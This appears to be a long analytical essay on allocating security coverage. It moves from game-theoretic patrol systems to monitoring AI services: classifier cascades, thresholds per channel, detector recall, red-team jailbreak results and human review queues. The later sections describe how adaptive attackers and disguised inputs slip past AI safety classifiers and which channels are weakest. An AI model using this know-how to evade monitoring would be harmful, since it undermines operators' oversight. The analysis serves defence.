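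In the lecture slides *Game Theory and Security* (2022), Tambe makes the stronger claim that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months. Tambe cites *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2009), testimony that the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave three months before the pilot. The testimony covers an independent evaluation of the service's general approach to choosing flights, and such an evaluation would not show whether IRIS outperforms a human scheduler.

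PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism) scheduled Coast Guard patrol boats. Boston adopted it in April 2011, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists New York, Los Angeles and other ports as later users. A 2013 version planned escorts for ferries, which is harder because the targets move too. Unlike ARMOR, PROTECT modeled attackers as favoring better targets but not always choosing the best one.

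Coast Guard data showed that patrols became less predictable. Tambe also reports a 350 percent rise in the defender's expected utility in Boston, but such a percentage means little because utility has no natural zero. Adding the same amount to every payoff would change the percentage without changing the patrols.

After the Coast Guard began using PROTECT, it reported more illicit activity in the port without using any extra boats. Better detection could explain the increase, but so could more smuggling. Craig Baldwin, a Coast Guard program manager, told USC Viterbi Magazine, "We think it's reduced the likelihood of an attack", but this was an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

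Tambe dates PROTECT to 2011–2017 and gives a start date but no end date for IRIS. Perrault and colleagues described IRIS as still deployed in 2020. It is unclear whether the marshals use it in 2026.

### Field tests against fare evaders and poachers

On the Los Angeles rail system, researchers had many offenders to study and direct access to the data. The potential losses are mostly unpaid fares, which are much easier to value than a terrorist attack. The first version of the patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, and once they had fallen behind, the rest of the schedule was useless. The researchers rebuilt the system, called TRUSTS, to account for interruptions and give officers their next step from wherever they were.

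They tested the new version over 21 days in 2013. Some patrols followed the game's schedules and others followed a baseline schedule that experts could adjust, under conditions that Tambe describes as identical. The game's schedules produced significantly more captures, warnings and violations per 30 minutes of patrol. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making*, the baseline patrols had the advantage of real-time knowledge, and the test was the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers.

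This trial is the best evidence that such a schedule can outperform experienced people in the field. But the researchers counted only the fare evaders who were caught, so a schedule that deterred every evader would have scored zero. Riders also had only three weeks to learn the new pattern and respond. Perrault and colleagues describe no regular use of the schedule after the trial.

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) directs rangers to places where poachers are likely to have set snares. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometers. The designers used past patrol records instead of asking experts for the poachers' payoffs. They divided each park into one-kilometer squares and trained a model on the records, together with features such as animal density and slope, to predict where rangers would find snares. The patrol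 records are biased toward places that rangers already visited.

In the first test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda that the model had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91 percent of earlier months. In a later eight-month test, rangers went to 27 areas, some with a high predicted threat and some with a low one. They found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat areas. Tambe describes further six-month tests in three protected areas in Uganda and Cambodia, with 24 areas in each.

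Rangers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary found 521 snares a month with PAWS in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018, before they used it. Nobody can say how much of the increase PAWS caused without knowing how far the rangers walked each year and whether poachers set more snares in 2019.

These tests support the predictions more than they support the game-theoretic part of PAWS. Comparing areas of high and low predicted threat shows that the model can rank them, but not that randomized patrols do better than sending rangers to the worst areas, or that the predictions stay accurate once poachers notice where the rangers go. Tambe describes the poachers as "not fully strategic". PAWS is therefore much closer than ARMOR was to the division by past incidents in the earlier example.

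It is also the system with the widest reach. Its designers have been adding it to SMART, the patrol-recording software that more than 800 protected areas use. In 2022 Tambe listed sites in seven countries, from Malaysia to Zambia.

### Where the savings figures come from

Supporters sometimes credit security games with saving the United States more than $100 million. The figure appears to rest on studies at CREATE, which von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, summarized with the following estimates in 2017 dollars:

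| System | Cost | Median net benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million | 304 |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million | 51 |
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million | 28 |

Without IRIS, the total would be about $64 million, so any claim of more than $100 million depends on the air marshals.

The ARMOR estimate is the easiest to check, because Maya sets out the calculation. It assumes that two police teams using ARMOR did the work of four teams without it. Four teams cost $5.39 million a year at regular pay. With a quarter of the work paid at overtime rates, using two teams instead of four saves $3.03 million a year, and extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year. Over ten years the benefits total $31.8 million, or $30.7 million after costs. A simulation of the uncertain inputs gives the slightly lower median in the table.

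More than 95 percent of the benefit therefore comes from the assumption that ARMOR halved the staff required. The assumption resembles the model result in which three dog teams outperformed six, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the airport police ran more checkpoints after 2007. The dollar benefit is best read as an estimate of what the same protection would have cost under the old methods, since the police did not necessarily spend less.

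Maya's sensitivity chart varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of a seizure, but not the assumption that ARMOR halved the staff needed. If ARMOR had allowed three teams to do the work of four, the net benefit would have fallen to about $15.6 million. If it had saved no staff, the seizures would still have been worth about $1.45 million over the decade, only slightly more than the cost of the system.

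The PROTECT estimate counts six years of past use and four years of expected future use. If Tambe is right that PROTECT ended in 2017, most or all of that future use never happened. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues still repeated the same estimate in a 2022 table of retrospective studies.

Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) give the method for IRIS in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*. They argue that, given a "rationality assumption", analysts can value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure the flights were to begin with. The assumption is presumably that the government spends on marshals only up to the point where the protection is worth its cost, so analysts can infer the value of the protection from the budget. On that assumption, a scheduling tool that slightly improves the effectiveness of a program costing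 around a billion dollars a year will appear to be worth a great deal. If the marshals are worth less than they cost, the estimate is too high.

CREATE describes itself as ARMOR's developer, and the government office that commissioned the studies had helped pay for the research. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they examined, and say that peer reviewers responded favorably. The projects were not a random sample. Coast Guard staff rated about 200 research products on likely use and impact to help select the first ten, which included ARMOR and PROTECT, and Maya warns that the selection does not represent the rest. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) estimated the combined net benefit of those ten at $54 million to $877 million.

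### Are air marshals worth scheduling?

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) asked how often terrorists would have to attack for air marshals to justify their cost. They considered one threat, a hijacking in which terrorists crash an airliner into a building, as on September 11, 2001. They put the cost of the marshals at $1.2 billion a year, including the seats airlines give up, and the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion.

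They then estimated how much the marshals add to other defenses. Screening, intelligence work, passengers, crew and hardened cockpit doors would together stop 93 percent of hijackings, on assumptions they consider cautious. They supposed that a marshal would be aboard 10 percent of hijacked flights, twice the usual estimate of coverage, and would always succeed. This raises the share of hijackings stopped by about 0.6 percentage points, which they round up to 1. The program breaks even when

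attacks per year × $50 billion × 0.01 = $1.2 billion,

that is, at 2.4 attacks a year that would otherwise succeed. Without the rounding, it would take about four. Even if both the loss and the marshals' contribution were twice as large, the program would need more than one such attack every two years. Stewart and Mueller would cut the marshals' budget by three quarters, double the program that arms pilots, and fit secondary barriers to protect the cockpit while its door is open. Restoring the marshals' full budget on top of that package would cost $900 million a year and reduce the risk by a further 0.1 percentage points.

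They also question the kind of attacker that security games assume. They argue that many terrorists plan badly and learn slowly, and that their choice of target often looks nearly random to anyone trying to predict it. Against such attackers, planning for a clever response would lose much of its benefit.

Government auditors reached similar conclusions about the marshals. GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) found that, seven years after the IRIS pilot began, the service based its deployments only partly on assessed risk. A former marshal writing in HSToday highlighted the report's finding that some of the risk ratings came from 30 experts' "intuitive, qualitative perceptions". GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that the TSA had no data on the marshals' effectiveness, though it had such data for passenger screening and explosives-detection dogs. The Department of Homeland Security's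 inspector general (DHS OIG) was blunter in the title of its audit, *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017). A second audit, DHS OIG (2018), found vulnerabilities in the marshals' work on international flights, the part of the service that IRIS was built for, and identified $394 million that the government could put to better use. Details of that audit are classified or restricted.

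Defenders of the scheduling systems can reply that these critics are answering a different question. In MIRI's interview *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, Tambe said his group asks whether an agency is better off than it was with human schedulers or a dice roll. IRIS could be the best way to assign marshals even if the country employs too many of them. Stewart and Mueller also modeled only one kind of attack, and they grant that marshals can move to new threats at short notice and probably deter some attackers. To allow for stronger deterrence, they raised the marshals' chance of stopping a hijacking from 10 to 25 percent in their model. Even then, the program would break even only if there were more than one otherwise successful attack a year.

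The reply justifies the schedules but not the $530 million in savings attributed to IRIS, because that figure depends on how much the marshals' protection is worth, which Stewart and Mueller and the auditors dispute. An operator of an AI system could also make the mistake of perfecting the division of reviewers among channels when the money would do more good if spent on a better classifier.

### What a monitoring team could borrow

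The most transferable practice is to have a computer randomize the schedule. People who try to be random tend to avoid repeats, as the Los Angeles police did with their checkpoints. Reviewers who decide each morning which channel to watch would probably do the same, and an attacker could exploit that pattern without knowing any game theory.

Writing down the values is also worthwhile, and the IRIS approach makes it manageable. The earlier example of four channels and thirteen categories of harm has 52 targets, which require 208 payoffs at four per target. If a team scored each channel and each category once and combined the scores by a fixed rule, it would need only 17 numbers. The scores would still be guesses, as they partly were for the air marshals, but colleagues could see and debate them.

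The schedule also has to leave people some discretion. The airport's dog handlers reacted badly to early schedules that dictated every movement and preferred ones that let them respond to events. Reviewers, like transit officers, will sometimes have to interrupt their scheduled work for an urgent case, so a plan should specify how to resume afterwards.

None of the five deployments showed that a game-based schedule reduced the number of attacks. Their field tests also did not compare the game's coverage with a simple random schedule weighted by target value, against opponents who had time to adapt. The gains could therefore have come mostly from randomizing properly and covering valuable targets more heavily, which an operator can do without solving a game.

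AI operators can test how well a coverage method works more easily than airport police could. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, investigators can often learn later which cases a system missed, and a company can try several strategies on live data. Misuse of AI systems shares at least some of these features. An operator could randomly assign accounts to game-based, value-weighted or uniform coverage for several months, then thoroughly recheck a random sample from each group to estimate how much harmful use each method missed.

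## When every input is screened: thresholds, false alarms and uneven classifiers

Airport police could not watch every terminal at once, but a classifier can score every message that reaches an AI system through a channel that has one. Real classifiers miss some attacks, and when every channel is screened, the attacker in the running example can gain only from those misses. An operator can reduce the misses only by building a better classifier or by blocking more harmless requests.

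### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on what it flags

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the effects of screening every input. It trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of traffic.

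Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute most of the saving in compute to a cascade, which runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one on the suspicious ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used a fast first layer to speed up object detection in images.

To reconstruct the savings, suppose the second check uses one unit of compute per exchange. In an intermediate version of the system, the first check was a smaller language model that used about a third of a unit and passed about 10 percent of traffic to the second. Average use was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units per exchange. The first check accounted for over three quarters of that.

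The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed 5.5 percent of traffic on to the next stage, so average computation fell to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

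A false alarm by the probe uses computing power but does not by itself block a user, so the operator can set the probe's threshold low. Fewer than 1 percent of the exchanges it sent to the stronger classifier ended in a refusal. The weakness of a cascade is that the stronger classifier never sees an attack the probe misses. If the probe sends on 98 percent of attacks and the stronger classifier flags 90 percent of those, the system catches about 88 percent of attacks, and improving the stronger classifier could not raise that above 98 percent.

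The headline figures overstate the improvement in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older system, it refused only 0.073 percent of real traffic. The intermediate cascade refused 0.036 percent, less than the final system's 0.050 percent. The clear gain is in computation, which fell to 3.5 percent of the older system's.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all refusals, including any that were correct. In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, 100 of them harmful, a 0.05 percent refusal rate would mean 500 refusals a day, at least 400 of them mistaken. In tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so a chemistry teacher would probably receive more mistaken refusals than a novelist.

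### Which harms, channels and users the screening reaches

These figures apply to a small part of the problem. When Anthropic introduced such classifiers for Claude Opus 4, it said they would block "a narrow class of harmful information". The rules and test questions that Cunningham and colleagues used all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main text reports no tests with images, audio or video. A probe reads the model's internal state instead of the raw input, so it might work on other channels with little extra compute, but this would need to be tested.

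Screening for more kinds of harm would produce more false alarms. Suppose an operator ran thirteen such systems, one for each of OpenAI's harm categories, and each refused a different 0.05 percent of traffic. Together they would refuse 0.65 percent, or 6,500 inputs a day on a service that receives a million. Probes need so little computing power that users' tolerance for refusals would probably limit the number of systems before computing power did.

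Anthropic seems to have reached this limit in biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. The company still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

Coverage can still fall short for other reasons. Anthropic lets some users use models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much larger gap, which lasted 11 months. A classifier's recall does not matter for exchanges it never reads, and an attacker who knows of such a gap has no reason to attack anywhere else.

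A developer who rents a model from another company usually cannot read its internal state, so cannot use a probe. The alternatives are to run a separate classifier, which is expensive for long videos, or to use a tool such as OpenAI's free one, which does not accept audio or video. The assumption that coverage is scarce may therefore well hold for video at a small AI company, though it fails for text at a large one.

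### Dividing false alarms among channels

Where a classifier checks every input, the operator's task is to divide false alarms among the channels by setting a threshold on each. An attack succeeds when the classifier misses it, so the attacker's expected gain on a channel is v(1 − recall). The operator wants to

minimize the largest v(1 − recall) on any channel,

subject to a cap on the total number of false alarms. Each channel contributes its number of harmless inputs multiplied by its false-alarm rate.

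In this example, a service receives 1,000,000 text inputs and 100,000 image inputs each day, nearly all of them harmless, and can tolerate 1,100 false alarms a day. A successful attack is worth 8 through text and 10 through images, as before. At a false-alarm rate of f, recall is f^0.1 for text and f^0.2 for images. These curves are invented, but their general shape is realistic, with recall rising steeply at first and then more slowly as f increases.

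| Division of false alarms | False alarms a day (text / images) | Recall (text / images) | Attacker's gain (text / images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1,000 / 100 | 50% / 25% | 3.99 / 7.49 |
| Most to images | 100 / 1,000 | 40% / 40% | 4.82 / 6.02 |
| Equalized gains | 1 / 1,099 | 26% / 41% | 5.94 / 5.94 |
| Equal rates, better image classifier | 1,000 / 100 | 50% / 50% | 3.99 / 4.99 |
| Equalized gains, better image classifier | 640 / 460 | 48% / 58% | 4.16 / 4.16 |

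When both false-alarm rates are set at 0.001, the attacker does best by choosing images, for a gain of 7.49. Rates of 0.0001 for text and 0.01 for images reduce the attacker's best gain to 6.02 with the same number of false alarms. This works because the image channel receives fewer inputs, so stricter screening there adds fewer false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 10,000 false alarms a day on text but only 1,000 on images.

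The exact optimum equalizes the two gains, as in the patrol game, but it is a bad plan. It allows about one false alarm a day on text and cuts recall there from 40 to 26 percent, while reducing the attacker's gain by only another 0.08. Accidental misuse would still arrive mostly as text, so the operator would miss more of it. The operator would also need several million harmless messages to check that the text classifier's false-alarm rate was one in a million.

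The last two rows show how much a better detector helps. If the image classifier were as good as the text classifier, even equal false-alarm rates would hold the attacker to 4.99. With the weaker classifier, the best division of false alarms holds the attacker to 5.94, and doubling the permitted false alarms would lower that only to about 5.35. In this example, an operator with money to spend should improve the image classifier before fine-tuning the thresholds.

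Randomizing is essential for patrols but has no advantage in setting thresholds. Each extra false alarm adds less recall than the one before, so alternating between a strict threshold and a loose one catches fewer attacks than a single threshold with the same average false-alarm rate. It also follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem that, provided the operator loses what the attacker gains, the best thresholds against an attacker who can see them are equally good against one who cannot. This is similar to Korzhyk and colleagues' result about secret patrols.

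### Earlier versions: email filters and airport passengers

*Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) solves a very similar problem for spear phishing, in which an attacker emails malicious messages to carefully chosen people. The organization can set a different filtering threshold for each employee. The attacker can target only a few employees without raising an alarm, and chooses those with the highest chance of a miss multiplied by expected damage. That product is v(1 − recall), with employees in place of channels.

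Laszka and colleagues count false alarms as losses instead of capping them. They assign each employee a loss for blocked legitimate mail, so blocking a message to the sales desk can count for more than blocking one to the archive. They also include a loss from ordinary malicious mail, whose senders do not choose their targets. An AI operator could use the first term to give more weight to false alarms on channels where refusals are especially annoying, and the second to account for accidental misuse, which the simple example above leaves out.

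In the best solution, many employees have the same expected damage from a targeted message. Some employees fall below this level because they are so unattractive to the attacker that the organization can set their filters with only ordinary malicious mail in mind. Others stay above it because a stricter filter would block too much legitimate mail, and the organization accepts that the attacker will target them. The common level determines the rest of the solution, so a computer only has to search over that one number.

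Laszka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on two public email collections and applied them to 31 invented employees. The thresholds chosen with their method led to lower losses than two uniform ones, however many employees the attacker could target. This was expected, because a uniform threshold is one of the method's options and the simulated attacker behaved exactly as they had assumed. The advantage also did not shrink as the attacker could target more employees, which is the more useful finding.

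Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016), in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks*, let the attacker approach employees one after another, and their thresholds again beat two benchmarks in experiments. Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, studied self-interested defenders who each set their own threshold. In their model, any equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, even though such defenders might be expected to push attackers onto one another and leave everyone worse off. Whether the same holds for competing AI companies is an open question.

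Airport passengers, too, all go through some form of screening. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models this as a threat screening game. The screener groups passengers by risk level and flight, then randomly assigns the passengers in each group to combinations of machines that differ in what they detect. The attacker chooses a flight, a time and a method of attack, but cannot choose a risk level.

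The same model suits an AI operator who can run a light check on every input but a heavy check on only some. Suppose the light check catches half the attacks on each of the four channels in the running example, and the heavy check catches 90 percent. The channels carry equal traffic, and the operator can apply the heavy check to a quarter of all inputs. The best plan applies it to 55 percent of images, 37 percent of text, 8 percent of audio and no video, which leaves the attacker an expected payoff of 2.81. This is the patrol game with the heavy check as the patrol. A cascade, which uses the light check's score to choose inputs for the heavy check, should do better whenever that score helps identify likely attacks. Random selection then makes sense only among inputs with similar scores.

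Brown and colleagues tested their model on randomly generated games, not on real passengers. Screening by risk and flight did better than screening by risk alone or treating everyone alike. This is unsurprising because, as with the email thresholds, the more flexible plan could hardly have done worse. Their model also assumes that the screener knows when everyone will arrive. In *Staying Ahead of the Game*, Mc Carthy, Vayanos and Tambe dropped that assumption and let the plan adjust as passengers arrive, with a penalty for queues that spill into the next period. During a surge of video uploads, an AI operator would likewise have to let the heavy check fall behind or skip some inputs.

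Mc Carthy and colleagues also give a formula for combining checks. If a passenger goes through two machines that detect a weapon with probabilities E₁ and E₂, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them detects it is

1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂).

The rule for combining classifiers can matter as much as their quality. Suppose two independent classifiers each have 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the operator blocks whatever either one flags, recall rises to 99 percent, but a million harmless inputs produce 19,900 false alarms. If the operator blocks only what both flag, the same inputs produce 100 false alarms, but recall falls to 81 percent.

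Anthropic's system falls between these rules. When the probe sends an exchange on to the classifier, the system adds 55 percent of the probe's score to 45 percent of the classifier's. In tests on attempted attacks, such combinations did better than either check alone. One reason seems to be that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did. It is still optimistic to assume that checks trained on much the same data make independent mistakes.

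### How much detectors catch in each channel

The thresholds are only as accurate as the recall figures used to calculate them. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models as screens on more than 183,000 text, image, audio and video samples. The table applies the models' average recalls to the values in the running example, with every channel fully screened. The false-alarm rates come from the same models' accuracy on ordinary harmless questions.

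| Channel | Average recall | False-alarm rate | Attacker's value | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.89 | 17% | 10 | 1.10 |
| Text | 0.86 | 10% | 8 | 1.12 |
| Audio | 0.90 | 12% | 6 | 0.60 |
| Video | 0.42 | 15% | 4 | 2.32 |

The attacker moves to video, which the single monitoring team left unwatched because it was worth so little. An attack there now yields 2.32, less than half the 5.11 the attacker could expect against the team. If the operator raised recall on video to just over 0.72, text would become the most attractive target.

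But video's poor result depends heavily on the test. The 0.42 is for harmful video on its own. On Video-SafetyBench, which pairs videos with written questions, average recall was 0.86. With that figure, video would become the attacker's worst option, at 0.56. The written question may give a detector more information, although harm that appears only when inputs are combined is a separate difficulty.

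The averages also hide large differences between detectors. Two models caught nearly all of the harmful videos, but their high recall is worth little because they also flagged at least half of the test items in which Wang and colleagues had replaced the video with a blank clip. Without those two, average recall on video alone falls to 0.31.

An operator would choose one detector rather than use the average of fifteen. MiMo-V2.5, the model with the best overall score, had a recall of 0.96 on images, 0.89 on text and audio, and 0.65 on video. It would limit the attacker's gain to 1.40, and the attacker would still use video. The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni, a dedicated screening model, had a recall of 0.08 on video alone, and the attacker would gain 3.68.

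Even MiMo-V2.5 flagged 1 or 2 percent of harmless inputs, at least twenty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses. At thresholds strict enough for a busy public service, these detectors would catch less, perhaps much less. Comparing channels at different false-alarm rates is also a little unfair, because a detector can achieve higher recall on one channel by raising more false alarms there. An operator would need each detector's full curve of recall against false-alarm rate, such as the f^0.1 in the example, but most published tests give only a single point.

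The weakest channel differs from one detector to the next. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models by F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The table gives averages for the four detectors that best show the contrast, with a dash where a model has no result.

| Detector | Text | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
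| LLaMA Guard 4 12B | 63 | 39 | 53 | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80 | 76 | 69 | – |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 77 | 47 | 45 | 84 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82 | 92 | 81 | 86 |

Images are the weakest channel for LLaMA Guard 4 and the strongest for GuardReasoner-Omni. An operator who replaced one with the other but kept the old thresholds could screen images far more strictly than necessary and text not strictly enough. However, F1 cannot be used directly in the threshold game because it depends on how common harmful inputs are in the test set.

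Results also vary within a channel. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scored almost 100 on one set of harmful audio and 45 on another. Some of the video sets are footage of crimes and violence. Recognizing a fight on film helps moderate uploads, but it is a different task from recognizing a request for harmful help.

Many voice systems transcribe speech and pass the transcript to a text model, as Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. This lets an operator screen audio with a mature text classifier, but transcription introduces errors and removes tone of voice. If transcripts preserved the harmful meaning of 95 percent of harmful recordings, a text classifier with a recall of 0.86 would catch about 82 percent of them. Other models process the sound directly. Aloufi and colleagues tested two such models and found that refusal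 rates and attack success rates differed systematically between spoken and written requests. An operator therefore can't assume that a safeguard measured on text works equally well on speech.

### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over attacks chosen in advance. An attacker who adapts drops whatever fails and builds on whatever works, rather than drawing from that set at random, so even a small share of misses can be enough for an attack to succeed.

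*Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. People who could keep trying did better than that figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack a system of the same generation, and four of the attacks the testers found worked on all eight target questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. By the testers' own account, finding one such attack took 27 hours on average.

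Attackers who adapt can also change which channel is weakest. Wang and colleagues include several sets of inputs that attackers have disguised. On the hardest of these, average recall was 0.43 for images, 0.41 for text and 0.60 for audio. An attacker limited to those methods would gain 5.70 through images, 4.72 through text and 2.40 through audio, compared with 2.32 through video on its own. An operator who relied on the overall averages would strengthen the video classifier while the attacker used images. The comparison is rough, because the hard sets differ between channels and some detectors caught nearly everything in the hardest text set while others caught nothing.

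Detectors can look especially good on material that resembles their training data. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni caught every harmful item in Video-SafetyBench, which Zhu and colleagues list among its training sources. On harmful videos from a collection that was new to it, it caught 8 percent when the videos came without text and 73 percent when they came with text. Video-SafetyBench also pairs its videos with text, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap between 8 percent and 100 percent.

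Fixed tests can err in the other direction by ignoring how useful the answer is. Disguising a request often makes the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. An attack that gets past the classifier may therefore be worth much less than v to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues still find the gap between the two disguises worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that do less damage to the answers.

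Live testing by people who can adapt is more informative, but it produces few events to count. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. At the intermediate cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about 1.7 such vulnerabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

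Test results also depend on who does the testing. None of the paid testers found an attack on the intermediate cascade that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes another source of skilled testers, two government bodies that examined several versions of the classifiers before release.

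Some researchers build an adaptive attacker into the measurement. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) measures how often attacks escape detection at a fixed false-alarm rate when the attacker knows the monitoring method, lacks only a secret key, and can send unlimited queries. A Stackelberg game makes a similar assumption, that the attacker sees the defender's strategy. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) goes further and describes a monitor by its worst-case error rates, so that the safety guarantee holds for any attacker. However, a real classifier's worst-case miss rate may be close to 100 percent, since there is usually some input that it always misses.

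Pramod and colleagues think that results on their own benchmark probably overstate real safety, because real attackers can devise attacks that no test set contains. They add that a flag can come too late, since stolen data, for instance, cannot be taken back. They therefore give a monitor credit only if its first flag on a conversation falls between the AI agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. For one of the two kinds of attack they studied, monitors that scored well by ordinary measures did poorly on this one. In the threshold game, recall should likewise count only the attacks that a classifier catches in time to stop the answer.

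## Human review: which flagged cases get read

When misuse is rare, most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, so an operator who banned every flagged user would ban mostly innocent people. Operators therefore have human reviewers decide whom to ban, but reviewers can read far fewer cases than the classifiers flag. Even an operator who can screen every input has to choose which flagged cases people read, and an attacker can respond by picking a channel whose flags mostly go unread.

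### From flag to decision

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how social media platforms choose which posts human reviewers read. Software decides whether to leave a new post up for now and whether to send it to reviewers. When a reviewer becomes free, the software also picks which waiting post that person reads next. The reviewer can then reverse the software's initial decision. An AI service makes similar decisions, but it first decides whether to answer a request, and the operator can't take back an answer once the user has read it.

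According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, if a user seems to be planning to harm others, the company routes the conversation to specialized pipelines, where "a small team" reads it.

The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) describes one such case in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). A financial analyst in Florida repeatedly typed threats to kill his former girlfriend into ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, the company's reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with text messages he had sent the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

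The consequences of an unread flag depend on whether the software answered the request. If it refused, the attack has already failed, and a reviewer is needed only to help users whose requests were harmless and to decide what to do about the account. If it answered, as it often must to limit mistaken refusals, the attack succeeds unless a reviewer reaches the case in time.

### Dividing 1,000 reviews between two queues

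Suppose classifiers raise 8,000 alerts a day on text and 2,000 on images, and reviewers can read 1,000 of them. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours, or about six people's workday. As in the running example, a successful attack is worth 8 through text and 10 through images. Assume for simplicity that every attack triggers one alert, and that reviewers choose at random within a queue and stop every attack whose alert they read. If they read r of the n alerts in a queue, the attacker's expected gain on that channel is v(1 − r/n), where v is the value of a successful attack through it.

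| Rule | Text alerts read | Image alerts read | Gain on text | Gain on images | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 1,000 (12.5%) | 0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Random choice from all alerts | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Images first | 0 | 1,000 (50%) | 8.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 500 reviews for each queue | 500 (6.25%) | 500 (25%) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If reviewers read the images first because an attack there does more damage, they leave text completely unread, and the attacker gains the full 8 by using it. Choosing at random from all the alerts is worse, because reviewers then read about the same share of each channel's alerts and the attacker gains 9 by using images, the more valuable channel. Giving each queue 500 reviews is best because it equalizes the attacker's gains from the two channels at 7.5.

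The split is even only because of these particular numbers. The first 400 reviews should all go to images, which lowers the gain there to 8, the value of text. The other 600 have to lower both gains together, and five in six of them go to text because that queue is much longer relative to its value. An operator with capacity for only 400 reviews should therefore leave the text alerts unread.

Hiring more reviewers helps only slowly. With R reviews a day, and at least 400, the attacker's gain under the best split is

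k = (10,000 − R) ÷ 1,200.

Doubling the number of reviewers lowers the gain from 7.5 to 6.67, and lowering it to 5 takes four times the original number. Halving the alerts on both channels without missing more attacks would also lower it to 6.67. If better classifiers raised only a tenth as many alerts, the original six reviewers could read them all.

### Random orders and caps

The example has two queues of fixed length and equal reviewing times. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, solved a more general version of the problem for hospitals. Hospitals give many employees broad access to medical records because they can't predict who will need them in an emergency. Some employees look up neighbors or relatives without good reason. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff opened records about 1.8 million times each workday, and the monitoring software raised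 more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could investigate.

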